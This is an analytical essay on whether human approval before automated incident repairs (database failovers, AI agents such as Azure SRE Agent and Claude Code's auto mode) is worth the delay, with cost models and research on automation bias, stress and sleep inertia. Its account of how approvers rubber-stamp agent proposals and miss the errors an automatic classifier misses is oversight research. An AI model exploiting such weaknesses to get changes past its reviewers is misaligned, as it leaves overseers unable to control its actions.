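# Human approval before automated changes during incidents: stress, time pressure and incomplete information

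## What a human checkpoint is, and the argument for having one during an incident

A human checkpoint holds a change that software has selected for a running system until a person decides whether it should take effect. Companies that run online services use checkpoints before the more drastic repairs their automation can make, and security teams use them before suspicious files are removed. Some nuclear plants have a similar arrangement with a time limit.

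Suppose a company's main database stops responding at 3:30 in the morning. Monitoring software detects the problem within seconds, selects a standby copy in another region, and prepares to move all the work there, a step engineers call a failover. Then it pauses and sends an approval request to the on-call engineer, who is woken by the phone alert. The request contains a few lines of evidence and buttons to approve or deny the failover. Customers cannot place orders while the request is pending. The engineer cannot yet tell whether the main database is dead or has only lost its network connection, or how many of the last minute's orders reached the standby before the trouble began.

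Microsoft's documentation for Azure SRE Agent, an AI agent that looks after systems in the company's cloud, describes a similar incident. At 3:47 a.m. an alert reports high memory use on a live service. The agent finds memory at 94% and no recent software release, retrieves a record of a restart that fixed a similar fault in January, and posts a proposal to restart the service, with Approve and Deny buttons underneath. A restart is a mild remedy, but a forced failover of an Azure database switches to the standby without waiting for the latest changes to arrive, and Microsoft warns that it can lose data. An engineer who wrongly approves the failover may lose some of the shop's orders, while one who wrongly refuses it keeps the shop shut.

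An *incident* is an unplanned failure or threat in a running system that somebody must deal with while it is still doing harm. An *automated change* is an alteration to a running system that software selects, and can carry out, without a person. The failover above is one, but it would not be if the engineer had thought of it and typed the command. The *approver* is the person whose decision the checkpoint waits for. A *pause* is any delay before a change takes effect. Every checkpoint creates a pause, but many pauses happen without a person deciding anything.

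### What happens if nobody answers

If the engineer sleeps through the message, what the software does next depends on which of four arrangements the company has chosen. People tend to group all four together as "human oversight". Three of them are adjacent steps on a well-known ten-step scale of automation, which *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reproduces. In the first, the computer acts if the human approves, so it waits while the engineer sleeps. In the second, it gives the human a limited time to veto, so it acts when that time runs out. In the third, it acts and then informs the human, so it has already made the change when it sends the message.

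A change that requires approval isn't made if nobody responds. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes a setting in Defender for Endpoint, a security product, that requires a person to approve the removal of any file. An unanswered request expires after seven days, which has the same effect as a rejection. The database outage would therefore last until somebody woke up. Companies limit the damage by promising a response time. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter on how the company staffs its emergency rota, gives five minutes as typical for urgent services and thirty for the rest. A service with a 99.99% availability target may be down for about 13 minutes in a quarter, according to the chapter, so a single five-minute response takes up more than a third of that time.

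In a veto window, a change goes ahead after a set time unless someone stops it. Boiling-water reactors use one. If the high-pressure pump fails to keep enough water over the core, an automatic system opens valves to lower the pressure in the vessel so that low-pressure pumps can get water in. The sudden drop is among the harshest things that can happen to the vessel, so nobody wants it without need. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) document *Final Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* explains that a timer therefore keeps the valves shut at first, and the operator can let it run, restart it, or block the action for good. Another NRC document gives the delay as about two minutes, which is enough time to step in if the water is already coming back or the signals are false. If the operator does nothing, the system depressurises the vessel, provided its other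 conditions are met.

Another arrangement is action followed by notice, where the software makes the change and tells someone afterwards. That person can only undo the change, which helps only if it is a *reversible change*, one that somebody can undo quickly enough to leave little lasting harm. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models in software security, sets a similar limit, allowing software to act without approval for each step only within a set of reversible actions with limited consequences. It also requires a person to watch and be able to halt the software as it acts.

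In the last arrangement, no person is involved, and the software waits for a set time and then proceeds by rule. The same reactor system has a timer of this kind. The system normally needs a signal of high pressure in the drywell, the chamber around the vessel, but a pipe that breaks outside the drywell may never produce that signal, so a second timer drops the requirement after a set period. Google has a gentler version in AI Operator, an AI agent that responds to alerts. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, says that after each repair the agent waits for a fixed period to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again only if it does not.

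Real systems mix these. AI Operator needs a person's approval for critical operations but acts alone on minor incidents, though a separate control layer can require approval for those too if it detects raised risk. Microsoft's advice varies by product. It recommends full automation for removing malware, and reports that customers who chose it had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed. Those customers picked their own setting, so they may differ in other ways, and the figure doesn't count harmless files removed by mistake. For production incidents handled by its Azure agent, Microsoft recommends approval. But the agent's incident response plans default to autonomous mode, so a team that doesn't change that setting gets no checkpoint.

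### Two arguments for a checkpoint

People who want a human to approve failovers usually have one of two reasons. The two are easy to confuse, but they support slightly different conclusions.

The context argument starts from what the software lacks:

1. Software selects a change from the signals that its designers connected to it.
2. Whether the change helps can depend on facts outside those signals.
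3. An approver has some of those facts, or can get them while the change waits.
4. The approver will use them, refusing changes that would do harm and letting most of the others through.
5. The harm this prevents is greater than the harm that the waiting does.

If all five premises hold, a person should decide. The argument applies well to database failover, where Microsoft calls it "imperative" that customers keep the decision in their own hands, so that they can weigh the effect of an outage against the data they might lose. The alternative is to leave the decision to Microsoft's service team, whose forced failovers move every enrolled database in a region, regardless of how up to date each standby is or what other services an application depends on. They also have a minimum grace period of one hour. Microsoft advises against relying on this option, even though a person makes the decision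 in both cases. The reason to prefer the customer is their knowledge of the application, and a person without that knowledge would not satisfy premise 3.

In the abstract of a talk on cognitive bias, Niall Richard Murphy of Google made the broader claim that being on call is really about using people's ability to "jump out of the system", since otherwise the software could just fix itself. His claim concerns unforeseen situations, where no designer could have connected the right signal in advance. It is plausible, though it describes people at their best.

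The haste argument starts from people at their worst:

1. Under pressure, people act quickly and from habit.
2. Modern tools let one quick action change an entire system, sometimes beyond repair.
3. A rash action during an incident can therefore do more harm than the original fault.
4. A forced stop between the impulse and the action gives deliberate thought a chance.
5. People use the stop for thinking, and the stop costs less than the rashness would have.

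Google's on-call chapter gives the usual grounds for premise 1. It says that stress hormones such as cortisol push people away from careful reasoning and towards "unreflective and unconsidered (but immediate) action". In its example, an alert goes off for the fourth time in a week. Somebody else's system caused the previous three, so the engineer assumes it caused this one too and looks no further. The chapter is company guidance that draws on some physiology and reports no test of engineers, though anyone who has been on call will probably recognise the situation.

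The context argument justifies waiting for a particular person who has the missing facts, and only for as long as that person needs. The haste argument justifies a delay, but it doesn't require a second opinion, or even that anyone approve the change afterward. A company that accepts only the haste argument might therefore do just as well with a pause.

### The difficulty

The haste argument is hard to reconcile with the context argument. If incidents make people think badly, an engineer may not be able to weigh evidence well at 3:30 in the morning, a minute after waking, as the context argument requires. Missing information causes similar trouble, because an outage that cuts the software off from its signals may also blank the dashboards that the engineer would check.

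The stress, time pressure and incomplete information of an incident weaken both the automation and the approver. They therefore support having a checkpoint only if the approver keeps some advantage over the automation under those conditions.

An approver can be useful without being the better judge overall, as long as they refuse a larger share of wrong changes than of helpful ones. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong changes that the approver refuses, and a *false refusal* is the rejection of a change that would have helped. Someone who refuses three in ten wrong changes and three in ten helpful ones has a catch rate of 30% but does no better than refusing three in ten changes at random.

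An organisation can easily misread its approval records, because a long run of approvals may mean either that the agent was right every time or that the engineer stopped reading. Microsoft advises teams to start its Azure agent in approval mode, watch for two to four weeks, and then automate whatever they consistently approve. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a stronger test at Google, where an agent moves beyond approval for a given kind of incident only after sustained success against answers that human experts have verified.

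### Bainbridge and the leftover tasks

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, is the classic account of how automation wears away the approver's advantage. Bainbridge observed that designers regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the rare and difficult cases that the designers could not work out how to automate, and no longer handles the easy cases that used to keep them in practice.

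Bainbridge described the damage to several kinds of skill and knowledge. Physical control skills fade without use, so a once-experienced operator who has spent a long time watching a machine may now be inexperienced at controlling it. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people most easily remember what they use often. Operators also need a sense of what the process is doing right now, which they cannot store up in advance. Those who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it. Someone who must step in suddenly has had no time to do this and acts on what Bainbridge called "minimum information".

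Only part of this applies to a checkpoint. Bainbridge was mostly concerned with an operator who has to take the controls, whereas an approver only has to say yes or no. Bainbridge also argued that people cannot stay alert watching a quiet display for much more than half an hour, but an approver doesn't need to watch anything, because their phone rings when a request arrives. Bainbridge's point about judging the computer's decisions applies fully. If a company installed the computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, then checking its decisions as it makes them is, in Bainbridge's words, "an impossible task" for a person. The person can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable, with no clear basis for doing so.

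The paper's argument is based on other people's studies, and it contains no measurement of how often approvers go wrong. Bainbridge thought that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure, and that in an emergency they may have time to work out what is happening if the process can safely keep running for several minutes. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge thought the plant should not be built.

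Bainbridge's remedy for fading skill was practice, on the real controls or a simulator. Google's on-call chapter likewise recommends that every engineer be on call at least once or twice a quarter, because people who lose touch with a quiet system discover the gaps in their knowledge only during an incident. Papapanagiotou and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills artificially, and want engineers to design the limits within which AI agents work. But their own agent passes an incident to a person when it cannot find the cause or when the case falls outside its safe limits, which leaves people with exactly the leftover work Bainbridge described. The agent does hand over its full investigation, which should help with the "minimum information", but the engineer then starts from the agent's account of the problem.

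### Automation bias

People who start from an automated system's assessment also risk *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to take the lack of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong, despite other available evidence. In *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA, Linda Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error happens when someone follows an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it.

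Both errors can happen at 3:30 a.m. The engineer makes a commission error by approving the failover while a graph on the next screen shows the main database coming back. An omission error is harder to see from the outside. The standby is twenty minutes out of date, but that isn't included in the request, so the engineer takes the absence of a warning as good news and nobody checks. A checkpoint offers little protection against omission errors in general, because it covers only the changes that the software proposes, and if the software misses the fault, no request arrives.

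Experts make these mistakes too. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that both experts and novices check automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. During an incident, people have many competing tasks. In Skitka's experiment, students flying a simulated aircraft followed most of the wrong prompts they received, even though they knew that their gauges were always right.

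*Builder, Defender, Breaker* sets the demanding condition that the approver should form a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation. The message on the engineer's phone starts with the recommendation, so the engineer will probably read it before forming a judgement.

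## When waiting for a person is worth the delay: the arithmetic

An approver who usually goes along with the software can still be worth waiting for, if the occasional refusal prevents enough harm. That depends on how often the software is wrong, how bad its mistakes are, and how much damage the incident does during the wait. A company can use these factors in one calculation to compare requiring approval with letting the software make each change immediately.

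Take the wrong proposals first. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed change is wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *W* the extra loss if a wrong change runs. The approver saves p·c·W per proposal on average. The other proposals, a share of 1 − p, would have helped. If the approver refuses a fraction *f* of them, and each such refusal adds a loss of *G* because engineers must fix the problem some slower way, false refusals cost (1 − p)·f·G. Finally, if each minute of waiting costs *k* and the decision takes *t* minutes, the company pays k·t on every proposal, whatever the approver decides. So:

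net benefit = p·c·W − (1 − p)·f·G − k·t

The last term is slightly harsh on the checkpoint, since time spent investigating a bad proposal also gives the eventual repair a head start.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a similar calculation for choosing between a person and a machine. It compares their misses and false alarms, weighted by how bad each error is and how often failures occur. A checkpoint adds a person after the machine instead of replacing it, so the delay must also be counted. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026), a paper on which steps an AI agent should take alone, has a formula closer to the one in this section. It sums the higher cost of each decision passed to a person and a penalty for each error the agent makes by itself. But it has no penalty for the person's errors, which amounts to setting c = 1 and f = 0.

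### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers, measured in minutes of outage. A company's automation proposes database failovers, and 5% of them are wrong (p = 0.05). A wrong failover adds 1,440 minutes, or one day, close to the 24 hours and 11 minutes of degraded service in GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018). The approver refuses 3% of good failovers (f = 0.03), and each such refusal adds 60 minutes (G = 60). Each minute of waiting adds a minute of outage (k = 1), and the approver takes ten minutes to decide (t = 10).

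Wrong failovers add an average of 0.05 × 1,440 = 72 minutes per proposal if nobody catches them. False refusals add 0.95 × 0.03 × 60 = 1.7 minutes, and waiting adds 10. To break even, the approver has to save 11.7 of those 72 minutes, which means catching about 16% of wrong failovers.

In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers stopped a dangerous command 13.6% of the time. If approvers stop dangerous commands at that rate, the checkpoint loses about 2 minutes per proposal. If they stop 70%, it saves about 39 minutes. With the flawless approver that *The Stochastic Gap* implies, it would save 62 minutes.

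Beating full automation may not be enough to justify a checkpoint, because the company could also switch the automation off and have engineers handle every outage by hand. That would avoid the 72 minutes per proposal lost to wrong failovers, but give up an hour on each of the 95% that would have helped, or 57 minutes per proposal. In this example, switching off therefore beats letting the software act alone by 15 minutes per proposal. A checkpoint has to catch about 37% of wrong failovers to do better than that, so a company whose approvers catch a quarter of them would be better off without the tool, even though its checkpoint beats full automation.

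The company can get *t* from its own records and estimate *k*, *W* and *G* from past outages. The catch rate is harder to measure because approval records are easy to misread. With the numbers above, an approver who catches 13.6% of wrong changes refuses about 35 proposals in a thousand, and one who catches 70% refuses about 64. Either figure could look like careful review. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing approvers directly by planting materially wrong proposals and blocking them before they can take effect.

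### How long to wait

So far the catch rate has been a fixed number, but an approver who has looked for ten minutes should catch more than one who has looked for one. A simple way to write this is

c(t) = m·(1 − e^(−t/τ))

where *m* is the highest catch rate the approver could reach with unlimited time, and *τ* sets how quickly they approach it. After τ minutes they have reached 63% of the ceiling, and after 2τ about 86%.

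Some evidence supports a curve of this shape. In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger fitted one to data from 416 airport screeners who looked for bombs in X-ray images of bags, and it explained about 80% of the variation on average. They interpreted the rising part of the curve as the result of searching longer, and the ceiling as the limit of what the image contains. An engineer's ceiling would similarly depend on what the available data can reveal. But the screeners took seconds, and an outage investigation may not follow the same curve closely.

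The best wait follows from comparing the next minute's gain with its cost. At time *t*, the catch rate is rising by (m/τ)·e^(−t/τ) per minute, so one more minute saves p·W times that amount and costs *k*. Early on the saving is larger, and later the cost is. The approver should decide when the two are equal:

(p·W·m/τ)·e^(−t/τ) = k

Solving for *t* gives

t* = τ·ln(p·W·m / (k·τ))

If m = 0.7 and τ = 10 and the other numbers stay the same, p·W·m is 50.4. Dividing by k·τ gives 5.04, whose natural logarithm is about 1.62. Multiplying that by τ gives a best wait of about 16 minutes. By then the approver catches 56% of wrong changes, and the checkpoint gains about 22.5 minutes per proposal. Waiting 5 minutes would gain 13 minutes, waiting 30 would gain 16, and waiting an hour would lose 11.

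*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives an equivalent formula for people who check AI-written work, and traces the mathematics to Koopman's search theory of the 1940s and 1950s. The formula implies that checking isn't worth any time if the software's error rate is below k·τ/(W·m), which is about 1% here. But to be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, the company would have to check about 300 proposals in a row and find them all correct. Microsoft advises watching its Azure agent for two to four weeks before automating, which would produce that many proposals only if the agent made 11 to 21 of the same kind a day.

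Better software doesn't at first reduce the catchable mistakes that slip through. Fewer of its proposals are wrong, so the approver rationally spends less time on each, and these mistakes stay at k·τ/W, about 0.7% of all proposals, until the software is good enough to need no checking. Lijo's version has no ceiling on detection, so there the result covers every mistake.

The best wait shrinks quickly when waiting becomes more expensive:

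| Loss per minute of waiting (k) | Best wait (minutes) | Catch rate by then | Net benefit (minutes of outage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 56% | +22.5 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 42% | +10.2 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 28% | +3.1 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 14% | −0.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1% | −1.7 |

At *k* = 4 the formula still gives a short wait for review, but false refusals cancel the gain, so the company should drop the checkpoint. The best wait depends on how *k* compares with *W*. If an online shop is twice as busy, a minute of waiting and a day of outage both cost twice as much, and the best wait doesn't change. *k* rises without *W* when the harm compounds, as when an intruder is copying files or the water over a reactor core is falling.

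The table also counts time only from when the approver starts looking. If the approver takes five minutes to wake up and open a laptop, those minutes add to the losses from waiting but provide no new information. At k = 1, the gain falls from 22.5 to 17.5, only slightly better than switching the automation off. At k = 2, the gain almost disappears.

Real checking happens in larger steps than the curve shows. In *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, Drury and Chi (1995) asked ten students to inspect circuit boards under different defect rates and costs, and the students stopped after one or two complete scans. An engineer will probably also finish a query once it is running. The 16 minutes is only a rough guide to scale, so the company shouldn't use it to set a timer.

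### Value of information

The approver must also learn something useful during those minutes. In decision theory, the *value of information* is how much better the expected result is when someone can learn a fact before choosing than when they make the best choice they can without it. If the approver would make the same choice whatever the fact was, learning it has no value.

In the worked example, a wrong approval loses 1,440 minutes and a wrong refusal loses 60, a ratio of 24 to 1. The engineer should therefore approve only if the chance that the failover is wrong is below 1 in 25, or 4%. Before any checks the chance is 5%, so the engineer should narrowly refuse. Suppose a graph raises it to 30%. That is alarming, but it doesn't change the decision, because the engineer was going to refuse anyway. A query showing that the standby has every recent order might lower the chance to 1%, in which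 case the engineer should approve and the shop can reopen an hour sooner. Which disk failed may matter a great deal the next day, but waiting to find out is worthwhile now only if some answer would change the decision.

This also limits how long it is worth waiting. Someone who could learn for certain whether each failover was wrong would save 57 minutes per proposal compared with refusing them all. So at k = 1, any investigation longer than that takes more time than it saves, however good it is. If the outage has blanked every screen the engineer might consult, a ten-minute pause adds ten minutes of delay and no information, unless the screens come back or someone phones with news.

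Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that it can be rational to turn down free information if you doubt that you will revise your beliefs correctly. I. J. Good argued in 1967 that someone who maximises expected value should always accept relevant free information, but Neth points out that Good's proof requires the person to be certain of revising their beliefs correctly. Neth's argument is about ideal rationality, not on-call work, but an engineer who knows that they misread unfamiliar graphs when half asleep has a reason to look at two instead of twenty.

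### Why a second check may add little

If two approvers each miss 30% of wrong changes, the pair will miss 30% of 30%, or 9%, only if their mistakes are independent.

Suppose two approvers read the same dashboard, and in 20% of wrong proposals a frozen sensor makes the dashboard look fine, so neither approver can catch the error. In the other 80%, each independently misses one in eight. Each approver then misses 30% of wrong proposals overall (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125), and the pair together misses about 21% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125 × 0.125). Adding the second approver raises the catch rate from 70% to 79%. If their judgements were fully independent, it would rise to 91%.

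With 72 minutes of possible savings per proposal, the independent approver would save about 15 minutes and the one who shares the dashboard about 6. If the second opinion takes ten more minutes, only the independent approver would save time overall.

Safety engineers in the nuclear industry have long adjusted for the way one person's failure can make the next person's more likely. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) describes five equations from a 1983 handbook, one for each level of dependence between two human actions. At the "high" level, a person who would fail 30% of the time alone fails 65% of the time after the previous person has failed. The handbook gave no documented basis for its values, and analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park's own estimates, from students running a simulated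 reactor, range from 20% to 100% dependence, but each is based on only one or two cases in which both actions failed.

Bringing in a new person doesn't necessarily help. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, a guide to another nuclear method, argue that linked errors come from a shared mistaken picture of the situation, which can persist through a change of crew and over long periods. People revise that picture when they get good enough information, whatever its source. By that reasoning, a second approver should look at different information from the first, such as customers' failed payments or the standby's own logs.

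The same problem affects the first approver, who checks the software's proposals. The catch rate counts only wrong proposals, which are the cases the software has already got wrong. If false readings caused those errors and the approver sees the same readings, they may catch almost none, even if they judge most incidents well. Anthropic's test offers slight evidence of this. Its automatic classifier and its human testers judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers stopped 137 of the 937 that the classifier blocked (about 15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it let through (about 5%). The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

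### Why rare errors push approvers towards yes

An approver can also have good evidence and still approve nearly everything. Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out bad cases from uncertain evidence, separates *sensitivity* (how well the evidence distinguishes wrong changes from good ones) from the *criterion* (how much suspicion the approver needs before refusing). Two approvers with the same sensitivity can have very different catch rates because one needs more suspicion before refusing.

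*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formula for the best criterion. In the terms used here, the approver should refuse when the evidence is at least this many times as likely to come from a wrong change as from a good one:

β* = ((1 − p)/p) × (G/W)

The first factor is the odds that a change is good, 19 to 1 in the example. These odds rise as errors get rarer, so the approver should need stronger evidence to refuse. The second factor is the ratio of the stakes, 60/1,440 or 1/24, which lowers the evidence needed. Multiplying them gives a threshold of 0.79, which is below 1, so the approver should refuse even when the evidence slightly favours the proposal.

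But people usually try to be right as often as possible, which means ignoring the stakes and using a criterion of 19. A fairly perceptive approver, with a sensitivity of 1.5 on the usual scale, would pick out the wrong failover about 86% of the time when shown one wrong and one good failover side by side. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a criterion of 19 would lead this approver to catch 11% of wrong failovers and refuse 0.3% of good ones. With a criterion of 0.79, the same person would catch 82% of wrong failovers and refuse 28% of good ones. After a ten-minute wait, the company loses about 2 minutes per proposal with the criterion of 19 and gains about 33 with the criterion of 0.79.

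Yet the first approver is mistaken on about 5% of proposals and the second on about 27%. Colleagues would notice the second approver's mistakes every week, when shops stayed shut for an extra hour for no good reason, but would rarely see the disaster that a refusal prevented. An organisation that judges approvers by how often they were right therefore encourages them to approve. Raising the catch rate without so many false refusals requires better evidence. This was an unstated assumption in the earlier example, where the catch rate rose from 13.6% to 70% while false refusals stayed at 3%.

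Experiments show that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1% and misses rose from 7% to 30%. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* mentions two likely reasons, a stricter threshold for calling something a target and a tendency to stop looking too early. More time should help with the second, but when Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, neither forcing people to respond more slowly nor pairing searchers worked. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

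Approving a failover isn't much like searching a picture, so the size of the effect may differ. The direction of the effect is also a concern for second approvers. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people who label images of blood cells, warns that reviewers who see the same low rate of positive cases can develop correlated errors. Two engineers on the same rota have approved the same long run of harmless requests, so they may share a habit of approving even if they look at different dashboards.

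### What the sum leaves out

The formula works with averages, so it treats a 5% chance of losing a day as equal to a certain loss of 72 minutes. But a company that a day's outage would bankrupt should accept extra delay to avoid one. It might even accept a checkpoint that loses 2 minutes per proposal, though at a catch rate of 13.6% the checkpoint would still miss about six in seven of the disasters. The formula also treats each request separately, when every harmless request may make the approver a little less attentive to the next. A night of interrupted sleep also harms the engineer in ways that minutes of outage don't measure. However, handling requests gives people some of the practice that Bainbridge worried they would lose.

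The sum also leaves out accountability, because it counts outages of the same length equally, whoever or whatever caused them. Customers and regulators may reasonably want a particular person who had the authority to stop a drastic change and can explain afterwards why they didn't. That can justify a checkpoint with a slightly negative net benefit, but only if the person had a real chance to refuse. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* argues that when approvals are a formality, the software in effect has more autonomy than the company's policy allows. The named approver then takes the blame for the software's decisions.

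Requiring human approval can also make a bad system look acceptable. *Streamlining Software Reviews* (2024) quotes Ben Green's warning that policies requiring human oversight can end up "legitimizing the use of faulty and controversial algorithms" without fixing the algorithms' underlying problems. A company could, for example, keep using the failover tool when it ought to switch it off, because someone approves each change.

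## What stress, broken sleep and time pressure do to a decision

Those calculations use catch rates for an approver who can concentrate. An engineer approving a change at 3:30 in the morning may have been awake for two minutes, with customers complaining and a director who has just joined the call. Psychologists have mostly studied stress, sudden waking and haste one at a time. In their experiments, sudden waking impairs performance severely but briefly, while stress impairs it less than accounts of on-call work usually suggest.

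### The stress response

The body reacts to a threat in two stages. Within seconds, the sympathetic nervous system releases adrenaline and noradrenaline, which raise the heart rate and sharpen alertness. A slower system, running from the brain to the adrenal glands, releases cortisol, which frees stored energy. Cortisol usually peaks about 20 to 40 minutes after the stress begins, so an engineer who answers within five minutes is mostly under the influence of adrenaline.

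In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook argued that emotional arousal narrows the range of cues people use. This can help at first, because people stop using irrelevant cues before relevant ones. If arousal keeps rising, they start to lose cues they need. An approver has to judge at least whether the main database has really failed and whether the standby is fit to take over. A red graph of failed orders draws attention to the first question, and a stressed approver may overlook the standby's delay if it is a small number on another page.

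Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, pooled 51 experiments with 2,486 participants to see which *executive functions*, the abilities people use to plan and to control what they do, suffer under stress. The table gives their estimates in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ. The last column converts each estimate into the rank of an average stressed person among 100 unstressed people, counting from the bottom.

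| Ability | What an approver might need it for | Effect of stress | Rank out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Remembering the standby's delay while reading the main database's logs | −0.20 | 42 |
| Cognitive flexibility | Dropping the first theory when a log contradicts it | −0.30 | 38 |
| Ignoring distractions | Reading on while chat messages arrive | −0.21 | 42 |
| Holding back a habitual action | Not pressing Approve by reflex | +0.30 | 62 |

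These effects are modest. An average person under stress still does better than about four in ten calm people. But the effect on working memory depended on how hard the task was. Stress made no clear difference when people had little to keep in mind (−0.05), but the effect was −0.30 when they had a lot. For demanding tasks in the most carefully controlled experiments, Shields and colleagues estimated an effect of −0.52, at which the average stressed person would do better than only about three in ten calm people. Comparing two databases through half a dozen graphs is also a demanding task.

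The flexibility estimate is less certain. It comes from six experiments with 280 people, and the plausible range runs from −0.58 to almost zero. A later experiment, *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching*, found a short-lived improvement. If the estimate is right, though, the loss of flexibility should worry a company most, because an approver who can't abandon a first theory will read every new log as support for it.

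### Does stress make people rash?

Shields and colleagues found that stress made people slightly better at stopping a habitual response (last row of the table). This is evidence against the haste argument, that people under pressure act quickly and from habit.

That finding may depend on how the experiments are classified. Dang (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, a commentary that shares its title with the meta-analysis, disputed how Shields and colleagues had classified several tests. In one, people press a key for every digit except one. Shields and colleagues counted it as a test of attention, but Dang counted it as a test of inhibition, the ability to hold back a response, and the benefit of stress then fell to 0.06, indistinguishable from zero. Shields (2017), in *Response*, defended the original classification but agreed that the effect of stress on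 inhibition remained unsettled. Neither side's figures show that stress makes inhibition worse.

The haste argument might still hold if stressed people prefer quick relief. For example, failing over at once could end the outage but leave a day of data repair. Psychologists measure such impatience by offering a smaller reward soon or a larger one later, such as €20 now or €40 in a month. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 comparisons from 11 experiments that put people under stress and then offered them such choices. The average effect was −0.18, slightly towards patience, with a plausible range from −0.57 to +0.20.

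A 2014 meta-analysis found that stress made people considerably more impatient, but most of its studies didn't put anyone under stress. Many used questionnaires about how stressful people's lives were, and people with harder lives may have other reasons to want money now. The newer result is better evidence about a sudden stressor, though it doesn't rule out a small rise in impatience. It covers only choices people made after the stressor ended, because Forbes and colleagues excluded experiments that ran the choice task during it. They also mention a recent replication that found no evidence that acute stress makes people act more from habit.

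Stress does not reliably push people towards risky choices. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* describes a meta-analysis in which stress affected decisions only where chasing rewards and taking risks was a losing strategy. In *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, people chose the risky option less often after stress. An approver's choice would be hard to predict from either result, because approving a failover and refusing it are both risky.

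Google's on-call chapter attributes unreflective action to stress hormones such as cortisol. Shields and colleagues compared the stress experiments with others in which people took cortisol as a drug. The drug had no overall effect on executive functions (effect size 0.03), even though a typical dose raises cortisol far more than stress does. The chapter's explanation is therefore too simple, though cortisol may still play a part in combination with other changes in the body.

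### Laboratory stress and real incidents

Researchers can't put volunteers through a real outage, so they induce stress with standard tasks. In the cold pressor task, people hold a hand in water at 4°C or below. In the Trier Social Stress Test, they give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of people who are judging them. Shields and colleagues rated the Trier test as fairly severe, and gave their highest ratings to experiences such as spending an hour as a mock prisoner of war.

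An incident call with a director listening is much like the Trier test, except that laboratory stress usually has nothing to do with the task that follows. One prominent theory, which Shields and colleagues discuss, holds that stress directs attention towards its own cause. Stress from a bucket of ice water would therefore draw attention away from a memory test, while stress from an outage would draw some attention to the outage itself, where the engineer needs it. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how badly stress affects the diagnosis of the main fault. They are probably a better guide to how stress affects memory for everything else the engineer should keep in mind, such as the state of the standby.

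Other differences suggest that the experiments understate the harm. The volunteers have little at stake, and Shields and colleagues found larger losses of working memory with more severe stressors. The losses also grew with the time since the stress began, although that trend partly reflected which experiments had the tightest controls. A ten-minute pause may not restore a stressed engineer's working memory.

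There is little evidence from real danger, and it is mixed. *Assessment of Changes in Executive Functions and Attention of Cadets* reports that military cadets improved on a test of searching and sequencing after parachute jumps, though this may be partly because they had practised the test. Nuclear safety analysts need numerical estimates of human error despite the limited evidence, and they multiply those estimates when stress is high.

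### The first minutes after waking

People perform worse for a while after waking, even if they have slept enough. Sleep researchers call this *sleep inertia*. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* reports durations from a few minutes to two hours, depending on the study. Sleep inertia is worse when someone wakes from deep sleep, is already short of sleep, or wakes between about 3 and 5 a.m.

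For *The Effects of Sleep Inertia on Decision-Making Performance* (Fire Code Reform Centre, 1997), the psychologists Danielle Pisani and Dorothy Bruck had 12 young adults practise a computer game in which the player sends a truck and a helicopter to fight forest fires as the wind changes. The volunteers then slept in a laboratory, where a fire alarm woke them twice during the night, once from deep sleep and once from dreaming sleep. Each time, they played ten three-minute rounds in bed. Their score was the share of trees and houses they saved, minus the share that would have survived if nobody had played.

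In the first three minutes after being woken from deep sleep, the participants scored 51% of their normal level. They scored 75%, 68% and 74% over the next three rounds, and 96% between 12 and 15 minutes after waking. After dreaming sleep they started at 65% and recovered less evenly, but were also back to normal by the fifth round. Twelve people is a small group, and they knew the alarm was part of an experiment.

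Google's typical five-minute response time for urgent services falls well within the period of grogginess. Going by these scores, an engineer who waited for the grogginess to pass would leave the shop shut for about 12 minutes before considering the failover.

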